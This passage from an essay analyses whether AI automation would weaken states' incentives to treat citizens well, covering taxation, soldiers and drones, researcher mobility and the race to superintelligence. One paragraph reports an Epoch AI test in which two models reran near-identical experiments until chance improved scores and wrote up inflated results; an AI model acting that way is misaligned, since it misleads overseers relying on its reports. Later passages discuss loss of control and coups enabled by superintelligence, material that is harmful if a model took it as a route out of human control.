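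Once states have adopted the machines, they must decide how much to spend on people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states compete mainly to keep themselves safe, and that automated labour could become the source of their economic strength. Drago and Laine infer that a state that taxed AI to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

Suppose two states each have machines that produce 100 units a year, and every 10 units reinvested add 2 to yearly output. The first state spends 30 per cent of its output on its people and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 14 per cent a year. The second spends 5 per cent on its people and grows by 19 per cent. After twenty years, the second state produces about 2.4 times as much as the first. In an economy that runs on human work, the first state might not fall behind at all, because healthy and educated people produce more. Under full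 automation, spending on people would no longer raise output, so competition between states would favour the one that neglected its people.

The pressure would ease as states grew richer, as long as the cost of supporting people rose more slowly than output. If each state's output reached 1,000 and spending on people stayed at 30 in the generous state and 5 in the harsher one, the first would grow by 19.4 per cent and the second by 19.9 per cent. *Anarchy as Architect* implies that a gap that small might not threaten the generous state's survival. Drago and Laine agree that abundance could soften competition, but argue that neither rivalry nor greed has a natural stopping point. The arithmetic suggests that the danger would be greatest early on, when supporting everyone still took a large share of output.

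### Is income from AI like income from oil?

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil because both need enormous amounts of capital, give control to a few owners, and can enrich a state without needing most of its people. The comparison is weakened by the fact that oil stays in the ground however badly a country is governed, and a ruler can pump it for decades with much the same methods. Income from AI depends on chips, power stations, data centres and eventually robots, which many companies make in several countries. It also depends on constant improvement, because a system that earns a lot this year may be worth little once a competitor offers a better or cheaper one.

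In these respects AI resembles manufacturing more than oil, and a ruler who relied on it for income might have to treat inventors and investors well. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) recalls that the Soviet Union grew quickly at first and then stagnated because it could not adapt to new technology. He warns that concentrating control over AI in a state or a few companies could stifle what it might produce.

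von Knebel gives a reason to doubt that the Soviet precedent will hold. Soviet planners failed partly because they could not process enough information, and AI might do that for them. He also finds the evidence that democracies innovate more to be mixed. One study of 132 countries found that autocracies were less innovative in technology, while others found no such link.

Drago and Laine would probably answer the whole objection by saying that improving AI is also work that AI could take over. They argue that the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse because AI keeps getting better and can replace officials and soldiers as well as workers. AI also can't run out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries, and so to educate its people, because it can't live on oil forever, but a state that lived on AI would have no such reason.

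The objection that AI differs from oil holds only while improving AI still requires people. If machines could do the research, make the chips and run the power stations, the industry would need no workers, and the difference would protect hardly anyone. Until then, it would protect only the people the industry needed. Factories gave millions of people leverage by employing them. An AI industry might depend on a few thousand researchers, and a ruler could give them excellent terms while neglecting everyone else, much as Ferdinando de' Medici protected foreign merchants and left the Jews of Florence in their ghetto.

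The analogy with oil also fails for countries that don't own the AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that oil companies had to bargain with the governments that controlled the oil, while AI companies present AI as a resource that they bring with them and that any country can "grow". The paper warns that this can hide what the companies take from their hosts. Carvalho thinks a few companies in the United States and China could dominate the world market. Other governments would then lose taxes on wages without gaining much income from AI. They might still need whatever their people could produce, but they would also have to please a foreign supplier, as the small Gulf monarchies had to please a foreign protector.

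### The road to full automation

Under partial automation, many people would still have something the state needs and they could withhold. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce the need for soldiers in the near term without replacing them, and he thinks governments may still need citizens' taxes to pay for wars. States also compete hard for engineers, and Chinese companies have recruited them from Taiwan and South Korea. But a country can recruit the engineers it needs without educating most of its population.

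The change might also come with little warning. In the example of the ruler who considers repression, people's share of revenue could fall from 90 per cent to 20 without altering his decision, but a further fall to 10 would reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern with a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, good wages and decent government halfway through would be little evidence that either will last.

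Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplied about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. The measure is useful but crude, because most companies that pay tax still employ people, and Norway stayed democratic while getting a much larger share of its revenue from oil than most countries get from any one industry.

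The order in which machines replace people could matter as much as the speed. If they replaced office workers first, soldiers and builders would keep their leverage, and a ruler would still need his army's loyalty. If they replaced soldiers and police first, he would still need workers but no longer have to fear them. Landlords in eastern Europe were in roughly that position when they tied scarce peasants to the land. Until machines replaced the workers too, people might be worse off than under full automation, because the ruler would have both the means and a reason to force them to work.

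### Losing power and suffering harm

People can lose their leverage without being mistreated. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less influence over the economy and the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. The argument from incentives implies that relative disempowerment is likely under full automation. Absolute disempowerment needs a further reason, such as a ruler who wants the money for something else or sees his people as a threat.

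Autocratic oil states with similar revenues can have very different living standards. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a more careful comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 in the same period, and most people remained very poor.

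Eibl and Hertog explain the difference largely by the threat of revolt, which led Oman's sultan to spend on his people. Von Knebel thinks elites might do the same under automation to secure their position, and that such autocracies could be the most stable because they would be popular. Drago and Laine are less hopeful, because a ruler who has bought off his people can always go back to repression, and surveillance and armed drones would weaken the threat that made him generous. If they are right, Oman's example shows only that a ruler who doesn't need his people's work can still treat them well while he fears revolt.

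He might still do so out of kindness, religion or pride, and it would cost him little if machines made the country rich enough. But like Gibbon's Romans under the good emperors, his people would have nothing to protect them from a bad heir.

People could also be harmed even if their ruler were not cruel. Kulveit and colleagues point out that machines and people need some of the same things, especially land and energy. If a data centre can pay ten times as much as a farmer or a household for the same electricity, suppliers will sell it to the data centre. A well-meaning ruler could reserve enough land and energy for his people, but his machines would then produce less than those of a rival who did not.

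## What could make rivalry reward citizens' rights even then?

Competition between states might still protect people after machines take over most work and fighting. Rulers might need a few people whom machines cannot replace, or investors who will build only where the courts are reliable. Free states might avoid mistakes that ruin their rivals. Even without these advantages, a country that nobody could conquer would be free to treat its people well, and might take in people from harsher countries.

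### Scarce human work

When machines do most tasks cheaply, the tasks they can't do may become very valuable. Suppose 100 factory workers make one engine a day, each doing one of 100 steps. Machines then take over 95 of the steps. If anyone can learn the other five, all 100 workers can move into them and the factory can make 20 engines a day, so a ruler would still gain from educating people and persuading them to stay. If only the five workers who already do those steps can do them, the factory still makes one engine a day, and the other 95 can't put pressure on the ruler by withholding their work.

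In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix expects something closer to the second outcome, in which AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. He argues that democracy became secure in rich countries when industry needed large numbers of semi-skilled workers. Their wages rose, incomes became more equal, and companies benefited from public schools and health care because they hired the people who used them. An AI company that hired only a small part of the workforce would have less reason to support public spending on them.

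Boix is more hopeful about democracies that are already rich. Between 1800 and 2007 democracy broke down 69 times, but never in a country with an income per head above 10,000 dollars. He thinks the rich mind taxes less as they grow richer, and that elections force politicians to respond when a new technology hurts voters. But most of those countries had grown rich through their people's work. The Gulf monarchies passed the same level of income by selling oil and did not become democracies. And elections protect voters only if politicians depend on those voters. In the United States, the richest 0.01 per cent of households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012.

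Scarce work gives people leverage over a ruler only if he needs that work done. Many people may always prefer human nurses, priests and footballers, who could earn a good living. But if the footballers emigrated, machines would still make the ruler's weapons. He would bargain harder to keep the engineers who maintained those machines. States already compete for AI researchers, but they can do so without giving anyone a vote.

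Privileges granted to useful newcomers have sometimes spread to the existing population. In medieval Poland, lords extended "German law" to native villages, probably because they hoped to collect higher rents there too. A ruler who gained nothing from most of his people would have no such reason to extend to them the privileges he gave researchers.

### Owners who can leave

Boix expects AI to make wealth less dependent on any one place, and like von Knebel he thinks movable wealth makes the rich more willing to accept democracy. His argument fits a trained AI model well, because the model is a file that its owner can copy to another continent. It fits the equipment less well, because a power station or a data centre's building is about as immovable as a field. The owner can ship the chips elsewhere, but a government can stop them at the border.

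The economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way companies lose power over a host government once they have built something there. A mining company can demand low taxes before it digs, but afterwards it can't take the mine away. AI companies might keep more of their power because their chips go out of date quickly. Suppose a data centre earns 30 a year and needs new chips every five years. A ruler who seizes it collects 150, and then nobody will sell him the next set. If he takes 10 a year in tax instead, the owner keeps replacing the chips, but he needs 15 years to collect 150. He will settle for the tax only if he expects to rule for more than 15 years and can't get chips some other way.

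Investors would mainly want predictable taxes, reliable electricity and courts that enforce contracts. A state can provide these without giving everyone freedom. In 2004 Dubai created a financial district with its own courts, which employ foreign judges and apply laws modelled on English common law. A bank there can sue a business partner before an experienced commercial judge, although the country's citizens can't vote their rulers out. This resembles Ferdinando de' Medici's charter for Livorno.

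A ruler can abolish a court that he created by decree, so investors might eventually want their own council with the power to stop him. Boix expects people without well-paid AI jobs to demand redistribution, which gives the owners of data centres a reason to keep those people off the council.

### Do free states make better decisions?

Freedom could still strengthen a state if it helped its leaders learn about mistakes and correct them. The economist Bryan Caplan makes part of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a totalitarian state, people are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. Caplan thinks this contributed to Stalin's failure to prepare for Hitler's invasion and to Hitler's decision to declare war on the United States. But he accepts that such states can be very good at achieving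 goals by concentrating resources, as Stalin did when he quickly built an atomic bomb.

An AI adviser can't be imprisoned, so it might tell a dictator things that his officials would not. But its makers might train it to avoid unwelcome answers. Since August 2023 Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to fit "socialist core values", as *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* describes. A ruler could keep a franker system for himself, though it might still learn from reports that frightened officials had falsified. He could also ignore its advice, as Stalin dismissed warnings of a German invasion in 1941. A parliament or court can sometimes stop a leader who ignores good advice, so states with these checks would keep that advantage even if dictators had excellent information.

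Inventors may also prefer free countries, where the government is less likely to seize what they create. The best-known evidence against relying on this is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They compared outbreaks of unrest across China with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI, and found that police bought more in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the AI reduced unrest, they looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. Purchases of AI by other government departments had no such effect.

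The contracts also made the companies more innovative. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. The government's demand for repression therefore helped these companies compete abroad, which is the opposite of what the fragmentation thesis would lead us to hope.

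Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, however, because the police hold the images that companies need to train it. The police have nothing comparable to offer a company that designs drugs or engines. Beraja and colleagues themselves say that China's political stability doesn't rest mainly on AI, and that its AI industry doesn't rest mainly on repression. They suggest that a ruler who keeps needing AI may find it easier to promise inventors that he won't seize their property. Such a promise would restrain the ruler, but for the benefit of inventors.

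Two years later, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) studied international trade in the technology. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with China as the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. Dictatorships and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China in years of unrest, but they did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. Their political institutions also tended to deteriorate around the time of the purchases, though this doesn't prove that the purchases caused the decline. Established democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI showed no decline in the quality of their elections.

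Other researchers doubt that AI gives dictators such a lasting advantage. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression spoils the data a ruler's AI is trained on, because frightened people hide what they think. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes how Chinese internet users invent puns and code words that are new to the software, so companies still need human censors. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

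A dictator whose own people don't speak openly can partly make up for the missing data by using data from people in other countries. Yang and his co-authors point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can help train AI for repression. Law thinks such data helps only a little with censorship, because people criticize the government in different words inside China than on foreign websites.

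Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) add, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, that no improvement in AI can remove the dilemma that false alarms create for the police. Suppose a system scans a million people for ten real threats and is right 99 per cent of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore most of the warnings or harass thousands of innocent people, some of whom may turn against the government.

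But better AI could make this dilemma much smaller. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would flag only about 100 innocent people, few enough for the police to investigate. The dilemma also depends on the ruler caring about a backlash. Under full automation he would lose little by arresting the wrong people, so he might arrest everyone on the list.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitoring project that found protest in China still increasing. This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, since surveillance could prevent some protests while falling wages or lost land caused a larger number of others. Carrozza and colleagues think surveillance technology helps governments that are still becoming authoritarian more than it helps China, which already had a dense network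 of police and neighbourhood committees. Those governments can now buy, within a few years, the kind of monitoring capacity that China took decades to build.

### When states rarely conquer one another

Selection may be too weak to eliminate free states even if they become less competitive. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes in *State Death* (2007) that about half the states on a map from 1816 no longer exist. Since 1945, however, hardly any state has disappeared through conquest. Fazal credits this largely to a norm against conquest that the United States has supported. She also finds that powerful states now tend to replace hostile governments, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, instead of annexing their countries. A foreign enemy can therefore still remove a government even if its country survives.

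Nuclear weapons give some states stronger protection, because a conqueror would risk losing its own cities. In the last section's example, a state that spent generously on its people had less than half its rival's output after twenty years. That state could probably still remain independent if it had nuclear weapons that its rival couldn't destroy in a first strike.

Weaker selection would also change the outcome in the invented example, where the republic has a strength of 10 and the warrior aristocracy has 14. If states could survive within 5 points of the strongest instead of 2, the republic would be safe. But the monarchy based on serfdom, with a strength of 9, would be safe too, and nothing would force the aristocracy to treat its people better. They would gain only if they could reform it themselves or leave.

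The evidence from real cases is mixed. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, a step few small countries could have risked in the eighteenth century, and has been a democracy ever since. In North Korea, a famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, yet the same family stayed in power and the country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In earlier centuries, a neighbour might well have conquered a state that weak.

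This protection may not last. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian provinces, so the norm against conquest doesn't stop every powerful state. AI might also make nuclear weapons a less reliable defence, for example by helping an attacker find submarines or shoot down missiles. If it did, countries that had fallen behind while supporting their people would be in danger again.

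### Why take in people you don't need?

Even in a world where tyrannies last, it helps to have somewhere else to go. Gibbon saw this when he compared Rome to a prison. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin likewise warns that people could not "vote with their feet" against a future world government. But a refuge is useful only if it admits people, and under full automation it would have no economic reason to admit them.

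States were in a similar position in July 1938, when unemployment was still high in many countries. Delegates from 32 states met that month at Évian, France, to discuss Jewish refugees from Nazi Germany. Most expressed sympathy but offered hardly any places. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, offered to take up to 100,000 people, probably to repair his reputation after his soldiers had massacred thousands of Haitians the year before. Fewer than 1,000 refugees settled in his country.

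Rivalry can itself give states a motive to accept refugees. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, about 200,000 people fled, and Western countries quickly resettled most of them. Sympathy was a large part of the reason, but every refugee also embarrassed the Soviet Union. This motive applies regardless of what refugees can produce, but only if they are fleeing a rival, so states may still turn away people fleeing an allied tyrant.

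Supporting refugees would also take a smaller share of national income as countries grew richer. Suppose a country of 10 million people has an average income of $40,000, and supporting a refugee costs $20,000 a year. Taking in 100,000 refugees would cost 0.5 per cent of national income. If machines raised incomes tenfold, it would cost 0.05 per cent, and the country would need only a little goodwill to take them in. But wealth doesn't guarantee goodwill. None of the Gulf monarchies has signed the 1951 Refugee Convention, which forbids states to send refugees back into danger. Boix recommends that rich countries gradually open their borders to workers from countries that AI leaves behind, but he expects a political backlash.

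A refuge can also save people without restraining the ruler they escape. In 1980 Fidel Castro allowed about 125,000 Cubans to leave for Florida, which rid him of many people who disliked his government. A ruler who no longer needed his subjects' work might be glad to see his critics go.

### Caplan's case against a world state

Caplan argues that free countries also weaken tyranny in places that people can't leave. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, though neither was close to collapse. Caplan thinks the new leaders were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices total control required, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A dictatorship can cut itself off from such comparisons, as North Korea has, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind them.

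A totalitarian world government would face neither problem. Its officials would have no freer country to compare their own with, and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that were all stagnating together might also last, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He thinks the risk depends heavily on whether there are other countries, though he acknowledges that his figures are guesses.

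The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than the present division into separate states. Bostrom has also argued that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subdue the others, so even if many states survive, they may not stay independent. Caplan doubted that a country could keep such a lead long enough. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, objects that anarchy between states is dangerous too. Kant hoped to avoid both dangers with a league of independent states under common laws.

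Full automation would weaken several parts of Caplan's argument. He thought that better surveillance alone would not make totalitarian rule last longer, because the real threat to it came from secret doubters inside the ruling party. If AI did the work of officials, a ruler would need fewer people in positions from which a doubter could rise to replace him. If AI also did the country's research, he could close the borders without falling so far behind. The country might be as rich as its freer neighbours, so comparing their output would not discredit his rule. His heirs could still compare how people lived in countries with equally good machines, as long as some of those countries had chosen to share the wealth and leave their people free.

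## What does the present contest over AI reward?

States competing over AI still depend mainly on their people's work and need people to fight. So if the argument about lost leverage is right, rivalry should still give rulers reasons to treat people well. But the concessions have gone mostly to recruits and a few researchers, and politicians and companies have often cited the rivalry as a reason to loosen limits on AI.

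### How much states still need workers

Korinek and Lockwood report in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue came from work in 2023. Payroll taxes supplied 36 per cent of revenue and individual income tax 49 per cent, and only about a fifth of that income tax came from business and investment income. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the two taxes brought in $2,831 billion of the government's $3,320 billion in revenue, or 85 per cent, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Corporate income tax brought in 23 per cent less than a year earlier, despite the boom in AI investment.

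OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) allows a comparison between countries, counting taxes at every level of government.

| Share of tax revenue, 2023 | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Both | Corporate income tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 26% | 38% | 65% | 6% |
| United States | 40% | 24% | 64% | 9% |
| Japan | 18% | 39% | 57% | 14% |
| France | 22% | 33% | 55% | 5% |
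| United Kingdom | 30% | 19% | 49% | 10% |
| Norway | 23% | 22% | 45% | 29% |

Some personal income tax falls on pensions, rents and dividends, but employees' pay supplied more than 60 per cent of it in 24 of the 29 countries in a separate OECD (2025) breakdown. That share has fallen in 19 countries since 2011, but governments have not come to rely on taxing capital instead. In the European Union, taxes on labour rose from 51.1 per cent of all tax revenue in 2023 to 51.5 per cent in 2024 (European Commission, 2026). China collects only about 8 per cent of its tax revenue from personal income tax, but its sales and company taxes also depend on people's work.

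None of these governments is close to the point where the ruler in the earlier example could drive people away without serious loss. But they don't depend on everyone equally. The best-paid tenth of Americans pay roughly 70 per cent of federal income tax, so the government would lose little revenue if many poorer workers paid none.

### Soldiers and drones

The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence on whether machines can replace soldiers. By most estimates, drones were causing more than half of casualties on both sides by 2025. In July of that year, a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to make Russian soldiers surrender. But most drones still needed crews, and infantry still had to hold ground. In January 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were avoiding the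 draft.

Ukraine has used both force and bargaining to find soldiers. In 2022 it barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, and in 2024 it lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25. American officials wanted the age lowered to 18. Ukraine instead offered men aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnias (about $24,000) for a year's service in February 2025. That August it let men aged 18 to 22 go abroad, and tens of thousands soon left.

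Ukrainians also forced a political concession during the war. In July 2025 parliament put two anti-corruption agencies under a prosecutor general whom the president had chosen. Thousands of people, including soldiers, protested, and within ten days President Zelensky signed a law restoring the agencies' independence. The European Union, which was helping to fund the state, had also objected, so it is hard to say how much the protesters achieved by themselves.

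Russia has relied more on money to recruit soldiers. When Vladimir Putin mobilized 300,000 men in September 2022, several hundred thousand others fled the country. He then avoided a second mass mobilization and recruited volunteers with signing bonuses that in some regions exceeded a year's pay. Oil and gas supplied a large share of the budget that paid for the bonuses. The threat of more people leaving may have made him more careful about whom he conscripted, but it did not give Russians any say in the war.

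Other European governments have decided that they need more soldiers. Denmark extended conscription to women in 2025, and Croatia's parliament voted that October to bring back two months of compulsory training. Germany passed a law in December 2025 that makes men turning 18 fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. It offers volunteers about €2,600 a month and leaves compulsory service to a further vote in parliament. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription once helped extend the vote, but these recruits can already vote. In Germany, having the vote probably helped them get good pay, because politicians preferred attracting volunteers to forcing voters' children to serve.

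### When could machines take over?

Forecasts of full automation differ by more than a decade. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that before 2029 an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

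They disagree mainly about how far AI can improve itself without many more chips or much new data. Better AI could do better AI research, which would produce still better AI, until the easy gains ran out. Erdil doubts that the evidence justifies much confidence in an enormous leap. But he expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, and his median date for machines that can do nearly everything is only about 14 years away.

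In October, the research group Epoch AI tested part of this loop by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the human method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. Adjusted for the extra time its method took, Sol's gain was 15 per cent of the human method's, while Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training still didn't match the human method.

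One failed task is weak evidence about the next few years, because the models are changing fast. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt. The testing organization METR found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A government could therefore lose much of its need for skilled workers before anyone had clearly measured the change.

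### Bidding for researchers and fencing them in

AI researchers should have more bargaining power than almost anyone, because they are scarce, valuable and able to work in many countries. Companies have bid heavily for them, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million. Governments have competed for them less consistently.

The United States has gained a great deal from researchers' freedom to move. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions. But in May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". In September President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa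 for skilled workers, initially for a year. Most people who switched to the visa from inside the country were exempt, including foreign students at American universities, but equally good researchers applying from abroad were not. A later rule gave better-paid applicants a better chance in the annual visa lottery, which helps AI researchers.

China has tried to attract foreign scientists while keeping its own at home. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young scientists and engineers come without a job offer. Earlier that year the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports.

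The AI company Manus is an example of a whole firm trying to leave China. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese officials began to examine whether the sale had broken export rules, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had stopped two of the founders from leaving China.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not selling access to them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. Such rules apply to technology rather than people, but a founder who can't take the company's models abroad has much less reason to leave.

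Europe has competed for researchers mostly by making them offers. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €500 million programme to attract researchers while the American government was cutting research grants and pressuring universities. She also promised to write the freedom of scientific research into European law. The fragmentation thesis predicts that governments will compete for people in roughly this way, by offering them legal rights. But this right would mainly benefit scientists, and the money is small compared with what American companies spend.

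Governments are bidding for other countries' researchers, and some are making it harder for their own to leave. Austria did both in the 1760s, when it recruited foreign settlers and imprisoned people who left for Russia. Domar's theory of serfdom helps explain why being valuable doesn't always make people free. A ruler who can't easily replace his best researchers has reason both to pay them well and to take their passports. Chinese AI researchers probably live far better than most of their compatriots, yet some have less freedom to travel.

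### Rivalry as an argument at home

Google's change of policy in February 2025 shows how the same rivalry can appear in arguments for and against limits on AI. The company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead, guided by freedom and respect for human rights. Those values might one day restrain Google, but the change immediately removed a specific restraint.

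The US Department of Defense made a similar argument in its January 2026 AI strategy. It described military AI as a race and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. It also wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

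Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cited the rivalry when he argued that democracies should use AI to defeat autocratic rivals, but not in ways that would make them more like those rivals. This is the clearest recent case of someone citing the contest with China as a reason to protect citizens from their own government. But the argument came from a company, and the government responded by punishing that company.

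Politicians have also cited rivalry between countries in arguments about laws for AI companies. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to bar American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, partly because they said a patchwork of rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and again described AI as a race with adversaries. In Europe, where officials worry about falling behind America and China, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, by up to 16 months.

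The same argument now appears in debates about tax. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, denies that AI will destroy the tax base. It also opposes shifting taxes from labour to capital, because this could discourage investment while China invests aggressively in AI. Korinek and Lockwood think governments will have to rely less on labour taxes, but they too advise against taxing AI equipment for now. They would tax consumption instead, and would tax the resources that AI systems accumulate only if those systems came to run companies by themselves. ITIF's argument could apply then too, since a country that taxed its AI systems would still have rivals that did not. Drago and Laine feared this kind of pressure, although so far it appears mostly in think-tank papers.

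Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that rivalry is a reason for AI companies to slow down. In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he says they should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal a superintelligent system, and the companies could no longer risk stopping even if they saw something going wrong.

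These cases can't show how often the argument works in each direction, or that rivalry caused the decisions. Google had commercial reasons to sell to armed forces, and most companies want fewer rules regardless of China. But the Senate vote shows that a legislature can reject the argument about China.

### Could the winner of the race stay free?

The case for racing is that an authoritarian state might otherwise be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. If superintelligence let that state defeat any rival, even a nuclear-armed one, free countries could lose their independence and there might be nowhere left to flee. Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have therefore argued that the United States and its allies must lead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme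 modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be this powerful. But they argue that a system able to defeat every foreign army would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over everyone else at home, making a successful coup much more likely. The controller might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman suggest that such a system should follow constitutional principles over its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. But choosing those principles and building them in would take time and public debate, and a race would force the work to be fast and secret. Close surveillance of the project's staff might also drive away the researchers it needed.

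They consider two other dangers, that a rival might attack to stop the project and that its builders might lose control of the AI. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If both outcomes are equally bad, America should race. But suppose a superintelligence under control also had a 15 per cent chance of ending American democracy, and that this was equally bad. The chance of disaster from racing would then be about 24 per cent, and America should hold back.

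Katzke and Futerman argue that once both countries see these dangers, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and racing each other is worth 1, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Each should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspections could provide that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 12, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do. People who want democracies to lead in effect believe something like this, because they think a democracy could win the race and remain a democracy.

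This argument for restraint wrongly treats a state as a single person. The end of democracy would be a disaster for most Americans, but not necessarily for the few who would control the AI. A president who expected to be among those few might still prefer to race. Voters and legislators could object where leaders have to answer to them, but secrecy would make it harder to know what to object to.

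Superintelligence also might not give any country such an advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leading country would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would be technically demanding. They suggest that the United States could instead reassure its rivals by committing not to threaten their survival, for example by training its AI to respect other countries' sovereignty. Rivals might not believe this commitment, because new leaders may take power, and even the current ones may want more once nobody can stop them. Americans would have the same reason to doubt a promise about their own rights, unless Congress and the courts could still enforce it after the system was built.
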